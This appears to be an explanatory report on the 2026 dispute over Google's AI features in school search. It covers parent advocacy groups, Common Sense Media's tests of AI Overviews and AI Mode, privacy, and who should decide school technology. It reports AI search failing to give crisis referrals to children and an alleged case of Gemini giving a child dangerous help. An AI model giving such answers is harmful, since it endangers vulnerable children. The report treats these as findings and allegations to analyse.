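Parents' groups and teachers mostly object that AI in school searches does students' work for them and gives children unsafe answers. They also worry about the data Google keeps on students, and they think schools, not a company, should decide whether to use AI in searches. These objections don't depend on Google's motives. Some groups also make claims about those motives, but they have less evidence for them.

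### The groups and what they want

Schools Beyond Screens existed before the dispute with Google. Lila Byock started it in Los Angeles because she was worried about her 11-year-old son's school iPad, as Carrillo reported in *Several states — and the LA public schools — are setting limits* (2026). The school once penalized him for not having the iPad in PE class. When Byock asked why so much learning had moved onto screens, she remembers being told, roughly, that the school had bought the devices during the pandemic and might as well keep using them.

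Parents formed the group in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), and it now has thousands of members nationwide. In April 2026, after months of petitions and demonstrations, the Los Angeles school board voted unanimously to limit screen time in every grade. The group's Washington chapter, Schools Beyond Screens DC, is campaigning against i-Ready, a reading and math program that Google doesn't make. The group's dispute with Google is therefore part of a wider campaign about classroom technology.

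Jodi Carreon, who runs the group, was excited about Google's off switch until she learned of the Search condition. By 13 November she had told NPR that parents were "very angry." Her first reaction suggests that Google could have had the group's support, at least briefly, if it had announced the new default without the condition.

The Los Angeles branch had better news that month, when the district hid AI Overviews without announcing it. The group asked parents for videos of their children's laptop screens, then contacted the district, which confirmed the change. Bridie Lee, a leader of the branch, told Ortutay and colleagues the change was "the talk of the playground," but the district hadn't told the group how it had hidden the overviews or how long they would stay hidden.

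Many parents and teachers would simply like Google Search as it was in about 2024, Ortutay and colleagues report. An AI-free version of Search would satisfy them, but probably not Josh Golin, executive director of the children's advocacy group Fairplay. He said on the day of the announcement that Google's "attempt to strong-arm schools" would probably backfire. In Fairplay's *Statement on Google Turning Off Search for Schools that Reject Google AI* (2026), he urged schools to turn off Google's AI tools as soon as they can, find search engines that protect privacy better, and teach research that goes beyond "search and click."

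Illinois Families for Public Schools planned to protest outside Google's Chicago office on 11 November, as part of a national day of rallies against "Big tech bullies in our schools." *Chicago parents protest Google's AI school policy* (Eng, 2026) reports that Karen Zaccor, a reelected school board member, is working with that group and Schools Beyond Screens on a resolution about AI, screen time and privacy.

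These groups are closely connected. Four Norms, a website for organizing parents, listed the rallies. Its founder, Matt Pulley, previously led a group on school screens in Fairplay's network, according to Dopamind Kids. Axios' *Inside the growing screen-free childhood movement* (2026) reports that Emily Boddy, who helps lead the American branch of another parents' movement, Smartphone Free Childhood, has worked with both Fairplay and Schools Beyond Screens. These connections help the groups organize, but they also make the number of groups complaining a poor guide to how many parents agree.

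### Harm to learning

Parents and teachers most often worry that students who get an answer from AI don't practice finding and comparing sources. Horvath and Bowen, the education experts who discussed Google's commercial motives, have similar concerns.

As evidence, the groups most often cite tests that Common Sense Media published in July 2026. According to the organization's *Google Search*, researchers ran 2,624 test interactions between 19 May and 1 July on accounts they had set up for children aged 11 and 15. The accounts used Family Link, Google's parental-control service, and had its filter for explicit content switched on. The questions covered homework, history, current events, mental health and several other subjects.

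For the homework test, the researchers gave AI Mode 180 assignments, half math problem sets and half humanities essays. It produced a complete answer, ready to hand in, every time. This is strong evidence that students can use AI Mode to avoid doing their homework. No students took part, so the test didn't measure how much less they learn as a result. To support the claim that they learn less, Common Sense Media relies on research showing that people learn by struggling with a problem.

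The homework result also applies only to AI Mode, which Los Angeles had already turned off for students. An AI Overview can answer a worksheet question, but a student who wants a whole essay would normally need a chatbot. The result therefore supports blocking AI Mode more than it supports blocking AI Overviews.

Common Sense Media's accuracy results are more relevant to AI Overviews. AI Overviews were right 85% to 90% of the time on questions with known answers, such as who holds a particular office. When a question assumed something false, such as a Senate vote that never took place, they corrected the mistake only about half the time, compared with about 80% for AI Mode.

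Both features did fairly well on history, where 92% of their answers were at least adequate. But when the researchers repeated a history question, 43% of the answers differed in ways that mattered. This is a particular problem for teachers, who can correct a textbook error for the whole class but can't know which answer each student saw on Google.

Some teachers may already be avoiding Google Search. Justin Reich, the MIT researcher who criticized the August rollout, told PBS in July that he had heard from educators who felt they could no longer send students to Google. He hadn't surveyed teachers but was confident that many fewer were having their classes use it.

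Google's answer to the worry about learning is Guided Learning. In January, Common Sense Media tested a version in the Gemini app for schools and found that students could easily switch out of it and that the app would then write a full essay if asked. Google may make the version in Search harder to leave. If it doesn't, Guided Learning will mostly help students who already want to do the work themselves.

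### Safety

Common Sense Media also tested what happens when a child tells Google about a serious problem. The researchers identified 214 prompts each for AI Overviews and AI Mode that should have led to a crisis line or a medical referral. AI Overviews provided one 58% of the time and AI Mode 77%. Google's AI search failed in all five categories of severe harm tested, which included self-harm, eating disorders and dangerous drugs. The researchers gave it their lowest rating, "unacceptable risk."

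Common Sense Media gives that rating to any product that fails often enough on a severe harm, however well the product does elsewhere. Google's AI did well on some tests. For example, when children expressed romantic feelings for it or said they were lonely, it reliably told them it was an AI and encouraged them to talk to other people.

AI Mode did all the homework, but it was also better than AI Overviews at recognizing a child in trouble. When Los Angeles turned off only AI Mode, students still had AI Overviews, which had done worse on safety.

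Google replied that the researchers had used "ambiguous and contrived" queries that don't reflect how people use Search. It also said it couldn't reproduce many of the results, and it told Education Week that its own tests had produced better answers.

Google is partly right to call the tests "contrived." The researchers wrote many of their questions to look for failures, and eWeek's *Google Disputes Child-Safety Report on AI Search as Control Gap Persists* notes that the tests didn't measure how often children get harmful answers. So parents can't use the 58% figure to judge how likely a child is to get help from an AI Overview outside the tests. But the word doesn't fit the homework test, since plenty of students would upload a worksheet and ask for the answers.

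Google's failure to reproduce the results is weak evidence against them. Its AI often gives different answers to the same question, so a bad answer may not appear the second time. Google had also seen a draft of the assessment and told Common Sense Media that it had made changes to address some of the prompts. Google's reply would be more convincing if it published its own tests.

The tests were also limited to accounts based in the San Francisco Bay Area, and none was a school account. The lack of school accounts may matter little because, according to Common Sense Media, the AI in Search works the same way for all users under 18.

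Removing the AI would not make Search entirely safe either. For some sensitive questions, Google showed the testers links without an AI answer, and a few of those links led to unsuitable forums. Common Sense Media prefers the box of crisis resources that Google already shows above some ordinary search results. A version of Search without AI could presumably keep that box.

The North Carolina parents who sued make the most serious allegation, that the Gemini chatbot gave their daughter dangerous help while she was in crisis. NPR described this as fact, but it is still an allegation. Even if true, it mainly supports Google's decision to turn Gemini off by default and is much weaker evidence against the Search condition.

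### Privacy

Golin calls Google "a surveillance and advertising company." In August, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media objected to a setting Google was introducing for search history and personalized recommendations. The setting would use students' saved activity and location data, and it would be on by default even for the school accounts of children under 18.

If Google keeps its promises to schools about ad targeting and AI training, Golin's description fits its wider business better than its school accounts. But Google does keep records of children's searches, and some parents will object to that however it uses them. T. Philip Nichols, who studies educational technology at Baylor University, told Carrillo that a textbook "is not reading you back," but school platforms in general collect data about how students use them so that companies can sell products back to schools.

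Privacy is a better reason to leave Google Search than to ask for a version without AI, since Google could save a student's history with or without AI. Parents who care most about privacy might welcome the condition tying Search to AI if it leads their district to switch search engines. Golin made a similar point when he told schools not to "fret about losing access to Google search."

### Who decides

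Cassie Creswell of Illinois Families for Public Schools told Eng it was "fundamentally problematic" for a for-profit company to dictate how technology works in schools. Google would reply that schools have a choice. At a press briefing the day before the announcement, Phillips said a school that wants AI off has "the choice to not have Search on at all," according to LA School Report's *New AI ‘Ultimatum’ Sparks Concern Over Google’s Power in California Schools*.

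Reich said that Google had asked schools to trust it when it sold them laptops and software, but "nobody asked" them whether they wanted AI Overviews. Many districts had chosen Google Search and built lessons around it before Google added AI Overviews. A district could reasonably object to this change even if it thought the AI was excellent.

Common Sense Media's main recommendation is that Google should give parents and schools control over the AI. But parents and schools don't always agree, and schools don't always consult parents. Lee accused big technology companies of trying to force policy on schools "without anyone's consent," but she was "thrilled" when the Los Angeles district removed AI Overviews without telling parents. The cases differ because parents elect the school board and had spoken at its committee meeting a few days earlier, but a parent who liked AI Overviews still had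 no more say in the district's decision than Lee had in Google's.

### Claims about Google's motives

Byock said in a statement that "educational value — not shareholder value" should determine what technology students use. That principle doesn't depend on Google's motives, but she also called the policy "a desperate attempt to maintain its stranglehold on public education." That accusation is hard to reconcile with Google's decision to switch off its search engine by default in all schools.

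Golin claims that Google's presence in schools has "everything to do with developing lifetime brand loyalty" and nothing to do with learning. The 2020 presentation gives some support to the point about loyalty, but he exaggerates in ruling out learning, since Google can want future customers and also make software that helps teachers.

The groups' case doesn't depend on these claims about motive. If internal records showed that Google had imposed the Search condition purely to save its engineers work, Byock and Golin would have to withdraw what they said about motive, but AI Mode would still do students' homework and districts would still have no way to get Search from Google without AI. Likewise, proof that Google only wanted money wouldn't show that AI Overviews are bad for children.

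### Who wants to keep Search or its AI?

Many critics want schools to keep Google Search. NPR reports that even advocates who want less technology in classrooms know teachers will have a problem if students can't "Google" something.

Teachers and parents who want to keep the AI in Search appear much less often in news coverage. That may be partly because reporters call campaign groups, and parents who are happy with AI Overviews have had no reason to form one. Hank Thiele, the Illinois superintendent, wants his students to use AI but objects to Google's "AI or nothing" approach.

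The broader use of AI in schools has more support. Agnew, Barnard and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence, Learning, and the Future of California Schools*, describe teachers using it to draft lesson plans and adapt materials, and students using it to brainstorm and summarize. They think it could help schools give students more targeted instruction, though they also have concerns. Very little of this requires AI in students' search results. A teacher can plan lessons with AI in a district that keeps it away from students, as teachers in New York are still allowed to do.

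Some people think the movement against classroom technology is going too far. Tracy Weeks, who works on education policy at the software company Instructure, told Carrillo that broad bans on screen time were "throwing the baby out with the bathwater," because watching videos passively is different from an interactive lesson. Instructure makes Canvas, a competitor to Google Classroom, so Weeks has a commercial interest in keeping students on screens. Kathy Steinhoff, a former teacher who is now a Democratic state representative in Missouri, doesn't have that interest, but she was wary of a bill that would have limited students to 45 minutes of screen time a day because she thought it was too rigid for teachers. She voted for it after it was changed to let districts write their own policies.

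Google has given in to teachers before, when it removed a "Homework Help" button from Chrome after they complained that it was "forcing AI into places it doesn't belong," according to The Daily Beast's *Google Chrome Removes ‘Homework Help’ Button After Backlash From Teachers*. But that button was a small browser feature, and Google probably cares much more about AI Overviews.

No public poll seems to have measured what parents or teachers think of the Search condition. The survey finding that three quarters of children use AI summaries doesn't show what their parents want. It isn't good evidence of what children want either, because the summaries appear automatically. Google has similarly treated adults' return to Search as evidence that they like AI Overviews. When Axios asked in 2025 why people couldn't turn the feature off, a company representative said people found the overviews "so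 helpful that they come back" and search more often, but some of them may be coming back for the links.

Votes give a rough idea of opinion. Eng reports that at least 11 of the members elected to Chicago's 21-seat school board in November had signed the pledge to support a three-year moratorium on generative AI. They would form a majority if they all keep their word. According to *Fortune*, lawmakers in at least 14 states have proposed limits on students' screen time, and Missouri's bill passed the state House with strong bipartisan support.

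Most of these votes were about screen time or generative AI in general. A parent could support limits on both and still not mind a short AI summary above the links. To find out whether parents object to AI in Search, a pollster would have to ask them whether they prefer Google Search with AI, Google Search without it, or a different search engine.
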